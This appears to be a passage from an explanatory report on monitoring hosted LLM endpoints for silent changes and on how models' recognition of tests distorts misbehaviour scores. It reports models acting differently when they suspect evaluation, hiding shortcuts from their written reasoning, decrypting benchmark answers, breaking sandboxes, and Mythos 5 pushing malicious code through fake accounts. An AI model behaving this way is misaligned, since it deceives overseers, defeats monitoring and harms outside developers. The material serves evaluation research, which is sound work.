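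The method also detected a line added to a system prompt. When Dima and colleagues told Llama 3 to ignore a statement that it was the saddest model ever, the average sentiment of its book reviews fell from 0.58 to 0.42. A similar line about being the happiest model also lowered the average, to 0.48. The test could show that something had changed, but the direction of the change in sentiment would have been a poor guide to the cause.

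Much smaller samples can work if the answers are very short. Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, ask models to pick from a short list of letters, numbers or colors, because different models favor different choices. With five such prompts and 250 requests, they usually detected when one of 16 models had replaced another. Each audit cost between $0.003 and $0.048.

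### Tracking the probabilities of single tokens

Some APIs return the probabilities of the likeliest next tokens along with the text. These reveal more than the chosen token does, because a token's probability can fall from 90% to 80% without changing the answer. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, send the single letter "x", request one token, and record the logarithms of the 5 to 20 highest probabilities. Repeated readings vary slightly because of rounding, so the method compares averages:

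S = average over tokens of |new mean log probability − old mean log probability|

Suppose three tokens have old means of −0.2, −2.0 and −4.0 and new means of −0.3, −1.7 and −4.5. S, the average absolute change, is then (0.1 + 0.3 + 0.5)/3, or 0.3. Repeatedly shuffling the old and new readings and recomputing S gives a p-value, as in Model Equality Testing.

The study compared three methods on 290 slightly altered versions of five small models, some altered by only a single step of extra training. AUROC measures how well each method distinguished altered models from unaltered ones.

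| Method | AUROC | Cost per year at GPT-4.1 prices |
|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | 0.92 | $0.14 |
| Accuracy on 100 algebra questions | 0.88 | $332 |
| Model Equality Testing | 0.67 | $146 |

The costs cover one answer to each prompt every hour, so a sample of ten takes ten hours to collect. The main drawback is that only 23% of the working endpoints on OpenRouter, a service that connects users to many providers, returned token probabilities.

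Chauvin and colleagues then checked 189 endpoints from ten providers every hour for more than four months, a total of 42.8 endpoint-years, or about 375,000 endpoint-hours. Testing every hour at the 5% level would have produced roughly 19,000 false alarms, so they used a much stricter rule. Each hour, they compared two neighboring windows of 24 readings. They flagged a change only if S exceeded 1.0 and was at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average for that endpoint.

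They found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints, or 0.86 per endpoint-year. An S of 1.0 means that token probabilities typically changed by a factor of about 2.7, so the rule probably missed many smaller changes. There was no independent record of changes, so some of the 37 may be false alarms. Thirty-four of the 37 affected open-weight models, which shows that published weights do not guarantee a stable hosted version.

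The study found no changes at OpenAI's 19 endpoints. A second study later recorded 129 different system fingerprints in two months from one of them, a GPT-4o version from August 2024. The studies covered different periods, but together they suggest that most new fingerprints do not reflect large changes in the answers.

When the researchers asked four providers about earlier suspected changes, xAI and Fireworks AI did not reply. Lambda and Nebius AI said they could not share details, and Nebius added that it makes changes regularly.

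### Prompts balanced between two answers

B3IT, short for Black-Box Border Input Tracking, achieves similar sensitivity without access to probabilities. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, look for prompts that leave a model almost exactly undecided between two next tokens. When only two tokens are in contention, the probability of the first is

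p = 1/(1 + exp(−Δ/T))

Here Δ is the first token's lead in the model's raw scores, and T is the temperature. Suppose a tiny change to the weights increases that lead by 0.01. The table shows the first token's probability before and after the change.

| Temperature | Tied tokens, before | Tied tokens, after | First token ahead by 2, before | First token ahead by 2, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.0% | 50.2% | 88.1% | 88.2% |
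| 0.1 | 50.0% | 52.5% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| 0.01 | 50.0% | 73.1% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| 0.001 | 50.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% |

At temperature 1, detecting the change with 80% probability would take about 630,000 answers from before it and as many from after it. At temperature 0.001, the same change makes the model go from choosing at random between the tied tokens to choosing the same one almost every time, so a few answers are enough. When one token is well ahead, lowering the temperature only makes the change harder to detect.

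To find tied prompts, B3IT sends many one-token prompts three times each at temperature zero and keeps those that produce differing answers. Exact ties should be extremely rare, but rounding creates some and can change which answer wins a near-tie. B3IT then selects five of these prompts and collects 50 reference answers to each. Every later check collects three new answers per prompt.

The simplest decision rule, reporting a change whenever an answer appears in one sample but not the other, would raise too many false alarms with only three new answers per prompt. An unchanged prompt that splits 50/50 between two answers gives three identical answers 25% of the time, so at least one of the five prompts would cause a false alarm in 76% of checks (1 − 0.75⁵).

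The experiments therefore used the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the old and new shares of each answer, averaged over the prompts. If the reference answers are split evenly between two answers, an unchanged model has an average distance of about 0.25. A model that always picks one of those two has a distance of 0.5, and one that always gives a new answer has a distance of 1. The evaluator reports a change when the average exceeds a chosen threshold.

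B3IT detected altered versions of nine small models with an AUROC of 0.90, and hourly checks cost $2.20 a year at GPT-4.1 prices. The closest text-only competitor, Model Equality Testing at temperature zero, reached 0.88 for $67. Checking token probabilities costs $0.14, less than B3IT mainly because it takes one request an hour instead of 15.

Chauvin and colleagues found suitable prompts for 78% of 131 commercial endpoints. They monitored 53 endpoints from an earlier list daily for 23 days and flagged eight whose average distance stayed below 0.5 for at least four days and then above 0.5 for at least four. Together AI's public changelog confirms one of these changes, in which the company redirected requests for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to a different model twice that size. Detecting such a large replacement does not show that B3IT can detect tiny changes to commercial endpoints.

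The endpoint survey also left out expensive models, so it provides little evidence about the most capable ones. Two endpoints were untestable because they hid the model's reasoning, which contained the first tokens it generated.

### Harmless alarms and missed changes

An alarm may have a cause other than a change in the model's weights. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that flagged a change at the hosting company Parasail in December 2025. Parasail confirmed that it had switched hardware providers after a machine failed. Someone tracking only the weights would count this as measurement drift.

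If several companies host the same open-weight model, comparing their endpoints can help identify the cause of a change. When only one endpoint changes, the cause is probably that company's hardware, software or copy of the weights. Some endpoints are too unstable for this comparison. In November 2025, nearly every check of DeepInfra's Kimi K2 endpoint set off an alarm, while checks of the endpoint run by the model's developer, Moonshot, set off none.

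Even a large difference in text may matter little for the behavior being studied. When Gao and colleagues compared pairs of endpoints on programming problems, the distance between the two endpoints' answers explained only 39% of the variation in their accuracy gaps. In the token-probability study, one alarm probably came from a superficial change in how the software converted tokens to text, since the probabilities had not changed.

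For safety monitoring, missing a real change is more serious than raising a false alarm. The answer to the test prompt "x" would stay the same if a provider added a filter that blocks only dangerous requests, or made long answers end sooner. Faults that affect few requests are also easy to miss. Even if the 2025 routing error in Anthropic's service had stayed at its peak of 16% of requests all day, it would have affected only about four of 24 hourly readings. A dishonest provider could also recognize the test prompts and send them to the old model.

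*Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), a study of companies that resell access to models, points out that passing Model Equality Testing does not prove that a provider is serving the advertised model, because the test covers only the sampled prompts. An evaluator tracking misbehavior should therefore also compare answers to some prompts from the misbehavior test.

### From an alarm to a full retest

Cheap, frequent checks can narrow down when a change happened. Leshin and colleagues take a new sample every few hours, compare it with a baseline, and combine the evidence using the same theory as e-processes. After an alarm, the newest sample becomes the baseline, so the log divides an endpoint's history into stable periods.

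In controlled tests with hourly samples, the monitor detected a new model, new serving software or reduced precision at the next check, but it needed 18 checks to detect a drop in temperature from 0.7 to 0.6. Because an alarm can come many checks after a change, the evaluator should look back through earlier samples to find when the change began.

The date of an alarm can help separate changes in the endpoint from changes in the rest of the setup. Suppose an agent misbehaved in 6% of runs in March and 10% in June, and the evaluator replaced the harness in May. The monitoring prompts go straight to the API, so the new harness cannot affect them. An alarm in April would be good evidence that the endpoint changed too, but it would not show how much of the rise came from each change.

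To separate the effect of the endpoint change from that of the new harness, the evaluator can run the full misbehavior test on the current endpoint with the old harness. If the agent misbehaves in 9% of runs, the change in the endpoint accounts for about 3 points and the new harness for about 1, apart from random error. This works only if the evaluator has kept the old harness and nothing else in the setup has changed.

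At the average rate in the token-probability study, alarms would trigger slightly less than one extra retest per endpoint each year. Scheduled retests are still necessary because the monitor can miss important changes. Before starting an expensive retest, the evaluator can confirm the alarm with a fresh sample and check the provider's changelog.

Abraham and Bucknall propose requiring providers to log changes to components such as system prompts and safety filters, and to repeat their full evaluations when capabilities or refusals change substantially. They also found that six of the nine developers had terms of service that restricted or could discourage benchmarking. The hosting company Replicate already offers a more direct check. It labels each version of a model with a code calculated from its contents and keeps old versions available, so an evaluator who records the code can later test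 that exact version.

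## When the model itself changes what the test measures

A lower misbehavior score may not mean that a newer version of a model behaves better in ordinary use, even if the evaluator tests exact versions under an unchanged setup. A language model may recognize that it is being tested and act differently, whereas a person's cortex is equally thick whether or not they know they are in a scanner. Models are also getting better at recognizing tests, since the scores that Li and colleagues measured with EvalDetectBench rose from older to newer releases at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Here the system under test is the model alone, and the evaluator wants to know how it behaves in ordinary use.

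### Two misbehavior rates in one score

A misbehavior score mixes two kinds of runs:

m = r × s + (1 − r) × u

Here m is the measured rate of misbehavior, and r is the share of runs in which the model suspects a test. The model misbehaves at rate s in those runs and at rate u in the others. If it never suspects a test in ordinary use, and the tasks there are similar to those in the test, u is also its rate of misbehavior in ordinary use.

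Suppose a new version recognizes tests more often but is otherwise identical to the old one.

| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Runs in which the model suspects a test (r) | 20% | 80% |
| Misbehavior when it suspects a test (s) | 1% | 1% |
| Misbehavior when it does not (u) | 10% | 10% |
| Test score (m) | 8.2% | 2.8% |
| Misbehavior in use | 10% | 10% |

The score falls by about two-thirds, from 8.2% (0.2 × 1% + 0.8 × 10%) to 2.8% (0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 10%), while users see no improvement. With 1,000 independent runs of each version, the fall would be 5.3 standard errors, so luck would not explain it. The setup stayed the same, so the fall is not measurement drift either. The model did change, but only in how often it recognized the test.

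Recognition can also make a model look worse. Gravity7's *The Evaluative Other*, an essay on evaluation awareness, contrasts two findings. In 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research found that a model's reasoning about being tested reduced its covert actions. In 2026, Google DeepMind researchers found that Gemini took more unethical actions when it interpreted an artificial scenario as a puzzle or a hacking exercise. In the Gemini case, s is higher than u, so a rise in recognition would raise the score.

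Ability scores have a similar problem. BrowseComp tests how well a model finds obscure information on the web. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) reports that in some cases the model recognized the test and decrypted the answers.

### Why a reference model does not reveal the effect

If the evaluator reruns an unchanged reference model on the same test, that model recognizes the test as often as before, and its score stays the same. The evaluator therefore estimates a setup effect of zero and attributes the whole drop from 8.2% to 2.8% to better behavior. ComBat would not remove this false improvement, because both versions ran under the same setup and would receive the same correction.

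A reference model can give the wrong correction when the setup changes too. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, the pseudonymous researcher peralice (2026) tested two versions of Claude Fable on a task built to tempt them to cheat. In half of the comparison, the prompt began with an extra line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behavior.

| | Cheating without the line | Cheating with the line |
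|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 57% | 53% |
| Fable 5.2 | 34% | 7% |
| Fall between versions | 23 points | 46 points |

Adding one sentence to the test setup doubled the apparent improvement. If an evaluator had added it between the two releases, using Fable 5.1 as the reference model would not have corrected for it, because that correction assumes that the change in setup shifts both models equally. The sentence lowered Fable 5.1's score by 0.16 on the logit scale. Adding 0.16 back to Fable 5.2's 7% gives a corrected rate of 8%, but Fable 5.2's rate without the sentence was 34%.

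This is tentative evidence from one task and a couple of days' work. Peralice also ran a wider set of tasks that tempt models to cheat, on which Fable 5.2 cheated about 10% of the time and Claude Opus 5.5 about 30%. But Fable 5.2 still cheated on an ordinary programming task with exploitable flaws, and peralice judged that it lied and exploited weak graders about as much as Opus 5.5. Fable 5.2's lower cheating rate on the tempting tasks may therefore not extend to other work.

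### The fall from Mythos 5 to Mythos 5.2

Claude Mythos 5.2 is the same underlying model as Fable 5.2, but Fable has stronger safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026). Before the November 2026 release, Anthropic tested whether Mythos 5.2 would reach outside a sandbox (an isolated environment) that it had deliberately weakened. Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 3.3% for Opus 5.5 and 39% for Mythos 5, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026).

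Mythos 5.2 also said more often than other recent Claude models that it suspected it was being tested, which Anthropic says makes its real-world behavior harder to predict. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tested a pre-release version and found that in 96% of runs, the model considered whether it was in an evaluation. The institute published this result in December in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026).

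We can estimate how much test recognition would produce the whole fall by assuming that a Claude model never misbehaves when it suspects a test and that its misbehavior rate in other runs has not changed. The score is then proportional to 1 − r, the share of runs in which the model does not suspect a test. For the score to fall from 39% to 3.1%, that share must have shrunk to 8% of its old value. If Mythos 5 never suspected a test, Mythos 5.2 would have to suspect a test in 92% of runs. If Mythos 5 suspected a test in half of its runs, Mythos 5.2 would have to do so in 96%.

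The institute's finding is consistent with that explanation but does not confirm it. The 96% comes from a different test, and a model that considers whether it is in an evaluation may decide that it is not. Opus 5.5 had nearly the same low score while voicing less suspicion, which is some evidence against the explanation, but it may have recognized the sandbox test without mentioning it. Mythos 5.2 broke out of this sandbox far less often than Mythos 5 did, but the figures cannot show how much of the drop came from better training and how much from recognizing the test.

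Anthropic's second measure of recognition uses readings of the model's internal activity. A judge counts the transcripts in which awareness of being tested seems to have shaped a real choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that the share was 43% for Mythos 5.2, 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. Those figures omit Mythos 5, so they do not show how much recognition rose over the period of the fall. Cheema mainly objects that Anthropic says little about whether recognition made Mythos 5.2 behave better or worse, or by how much.

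UK AISI ran into the same difficulty in a separate investigation in July 2026, when it gave Mythos 5 hacking exercises with access to the real internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organizations in 9 of 43 runs. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a developer's project and used fake accounts to press for approval.

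For *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (2026), Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues then built 100 simulated hacking exercises to see how often models would attack an outsider in this way. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code in 60% of runs, Opus 5 in 1%, Mythos 5.1 in 0.3% and Opus 5.5 in none. But Mythos 5 mentioned that it might be in an alignment test in only 2% of runs, and the later Claude models mentioned this much more often. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic suggests better training as a reason for the improvement, while UK AISI cannot rule out that the later models behaved better because they recognised the test.

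The drop is large enough to suggest at least some real improvement. Under the same assumptions as before, recognition alone could lower the rate from 60% to 0.3% only if Mythos 5.1 recognized the test in 99.5% of runs. If it recognized the test in 90% of runs, its rate in the rest could be at most 3%. However, the runs in which it didn't recognize the test may differ from the others, perhaps because the least tempting scenarios also look the least like tests.

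Järviniemi and colleagues also had to separate two beliefs that can affect the score in opposite directions. A model that suspects an alignment test may behave better, while one that thinks its targets are simulated may be more willing to attack them. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of runs that its tool results were fabricated, and it attacked in 32% of runs. Its attack rate against real targets could be lower, or it could be higher if the model also guessed that it was in an alignment test.

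A model's answers about what it believes may not match how it acts. In a reconstruction of the July incident, the researchers added up to 16 pieces of information to Mythos 5's notes, suggesting or stating that the developer was a real person with no part in the exercise. When asked directly, Mythos 5 increasingly said that an attack would harm someone real, but it still attacked in every sample when it went back to the task. Even after the researchers added a section telling it not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 samples.

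### When training changes what the model writes

Evaluators usually estimate r from a model's written reasoning, but training can change how much that reasoning reveals. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Google, October 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts on tasks was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning as well. Shortcuts that the model openly discussed fell by 61%, while the share of shortcuts it didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

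If both figures describe the same set of shortcuts, the model would have discussed about 89 of every 100 shortcuts before the accident and hidden about 11. Afterward, it would have discussed about 35 and hidden about 20. The true total would have fallen by 46%, while the number of hidden shortcuts would have nearly doubled. Someone who counted only the discussed shortcuts would have reported a larger improvement and missed the increase in hidden ones.

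The penalty changed the link between the indicator and the behavior. A model could avoid the penalty by taking fewer shortcuts or by leaving them out of its reasoning, and training rewards both. Before the accident, an evaluator could have estimated the total number of shortcuts by multiplying the number discussed in the reasoning by 1.13 (1/0.888). Afterward, the right multiplier would have been 1.57 (1/0.636). Google cites the episode as a reason not to penalize what a model writes in its reasoning.

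Anthropic made a similar mistake when it accidentally trained against the written reasoning of an earlier Mythos model and Opus 4.7 in about 7.8% of training episodes, according to *where we are on evaluation awareness*, a review of the subject. The review suggests this may have taught the models to keep some thoughts out of their written reasoning. Pressure during the test may have a similar effect. 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the UK institute's findings, mentions that OpenAI's agents wrote noticeably less reasoning when told a monitor was watching.

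How often a model says it suspects a test is therefore a lower bound on how often it recognizes one, and the gap between the two can change from one version to the next. In an earlier result, training OpenAI's o3 against scheming cut its covert actions from 13% to 0.4%, while its stated awareness of tests rose from 2.3% to 4.5%, according to the Longterm Wiki. A rise that small could have lowered the rate of covert actions only from 13% to about 12.7%, so either the training worked or o3 recognized many more tests than it mentioned.

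*Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk published by the research organization FAR.AI, explains that the researchers removed examples showing evaluation awareness from the training data because they did not want to teach it. Awareness still rose, even though the training run was very small.

Tools that read a model's internal activity can reveal some cases in which the model believes it is being tested but does not say so. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one model to describe another's activity in words and a second model to rebuild the activity from that description. The descriptions revealed such cases in Opus 4.6. They may also contain invented details, so they need confirmation by other methods.

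### Varying how realistic the test is

One remedy is to give the old and new versions both an obvious test and a more realistic one. If recognition is holding misbehavior down, the score should rise as the test becomes harder to recognize. With recognition rates r₁ and r₂ and scores m₁ and m₂ for the obvious and realistic tests, an evaluator can estimate the rate with no recognition:

u = m₂ + r₂ × (m₂ − m₁)/(r₁ − r₂)

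In the earlier example, the new version recognizes the obvious test in 80% of runs and scores 2.8%. Suppose it recognizes the realistic test in 30% of runs and scores 7.3%. The estimate is 7.3 + 0.3 × (7.3 − 2.8)/(0.8 − 0.3), or 10%. If the old version's recognition falls from 20% on the obvious test to 5% on the realistic one, and its score rises from 8.2% to 9.55%, the formula also gives 10%, so the apparent improvement between versions disappears.

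The estimate does not require the evaluator to detect every suspicion. If the model states half of its suspicions in each test, the errors cancel and the estimate is still 10%. But if both measured rates are 20 points too low, at 60% and 10%, the formula gives 8.2%. The formula also assumes that realism affects only recognition, so the two tests need to offer the same temptations and be equally difficult.

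It is hard to remove the signs of a test from a prompt without changing anything else. The review describes a method by Xiong and colleagues that removes these signs while keeping the prompt's meaning. The rewritten prompts reduced deception by about 25% on average across several leading models of 2025. The models may have been more deceptive with the original prompts because they detected signs of a test. But the rewritten prompts were also shorter and less structured, which could also have changed the answers.

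Attempts to make tests convincing have had mixed results. In one experiment that the review cites, simple additions such as typos sharply reduced models' recognition of tests. The Longterm Wiki reports that rewriting scenarios about scheming was much less successful, lowering the estimated probability that they were tests from 0.90–0.98 to 0.80–0.90. Ivanov, who worked on those scenarios, says a newer set is indistinguishable from production data.

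Realistic tests can also lose their value if developers train on them. The review reports that recognition of one set of artificial scenarios rose from 20% to 80% during the later training of Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which Anthropic had used very similar scenarios. METR found another sign of the problem in Opus 4.6, which pretended to be aligned on paraphrased test prompts but not on the original, published ones, so an evaluator who used only the originals would have missed it.

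Keeping realistic variants private would slow this process. *Models probably should not know so much about how we train* (Cam, 2026) suggests that developers could also filter information about specific tests from the training data, but acknowledges that the case for this rests heavily on intuition and conceptual argument.

Evaluators should analyze results by prompt version rather than by what the model says about the prompt. *eval related prompt cues predicted refusal shifts*, which covers 32,000 runs of six models, found that test-like prompts predicted changes in refusals more reliably than statements in the model's reasoning that it was being tested. This result is correlational. Randomly assigning each task to an obviously test-like prompt or a realistic one would give stronger evidence, because the tasks in the two groups would then differ only by chance.

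### Comparing test scores with real use

Records of real use avoid the artificial scenarios used in tests. Anthropic reports that its monitoring of Mythos 5.1 found problem behavior in fewer than 0.01% of completions and no cases of long-term strategic deception. If the rate of problem behavior falls from one version to the next in tests but not in real use, test recognition is a likely explanation.

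The two rates are not directly comparable, because tests give a model more opportunities to misbehave than ordinary work does. Suppose 1 task in 1,000 gives a model the chance to misuse a credential, and the model does so in 5% of those cases. The rate over all tasks is 0.005%, which sounds negligible. A useful comparison needs the number of opportunities as well as the number of misuses. It also needs a lot of data, since an evaluator would have to examine about 300,000 tasks to have a 95% chance of seeing a behavior that occurs in 1 task in 100,000.

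Searching so many records is error-prone. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a scan of about 141,000 transcripts of hacking tests that found three cases of unauthorized access to real systems. The scan had missed a set of transcripts containing a fourth. Anthropic then widened the search to 481 million transcripts, mostly from its own testing and training rather than from customers. A first pass flagged 9.2 million for Claude to review, and the review found the same four incidents and no others that were as serious.

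A monitor can also miss misbehavior in a transcript it has reviewed if the model's excuse is convincing. Järviniemi and colleagues note that Anthropic's monitor would probably not have flagged Mythos 5's conduct in one of these incidents, because the model's faulty reasoning made its actions look legitimate. If newer models give more convincing excuses, the recorded rate of misbehavior will fall even if their behavior hasn't improved.

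The tasks change over time as well. Customers may give a more capable model longer jobs and wider access, which creates more opportunities to misbehave. An evaluator can hold the tasks constant by giving both versions the same saved requests from real users. OpenAI has built tests from real traffic with identifying details removed, and according to the review, models could barely distinguish these tests from actual use. This method works best for conversations. If an agent takes a different action from the one in the saved session, it needs an environment that can respond, and a simulated environment may reveal that it is a test.

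### Changing recognition inside the model

Researchers with access to a model's weights can try to alter its recognition of tests directly, using a method called steering. They find a pattern of internal activity that is stronger when the model classifies its situation as a test, then add or subtract that pattern while the model runs. Li and colleagues cite several studies in which steering changed safety-relevant behavior. This is better evidence of cause than a correlation between test recognition and good behavior.

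When Anthropic suppressed such patterns in Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model misbehaved more often, so recognizing tests had probably been improving its scores. In another model, steering reduced stated awareness but had little effect on misbehavior. Recognition may have had little influence on that model's behavior, or steering may have stopped the model from mentioning its suspicion without removing it, a weakness the review points out.

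Steering may also affect behavior by disrupting the model's thinking in general. Evaluators can check for this by applying unrelated patterns of the same strength. If those raise misbehavior just as much, the change had little to do with recognition. According to the review, models can also learn to detect steering, especially if developers use it in training as well as in tests.

To measure a trend, the evaluator has to steer both versions of the model. Because their internal patterns differ, the same amount of steering may remove most of the test recognition in one and little in the other. If the gap between the versions shrinks as steering gets stronger, recognition probably contributed to the apparent improvement. A gap that persists is harder to interpret unless a separate measurement confirms that steering worked equally well in both.
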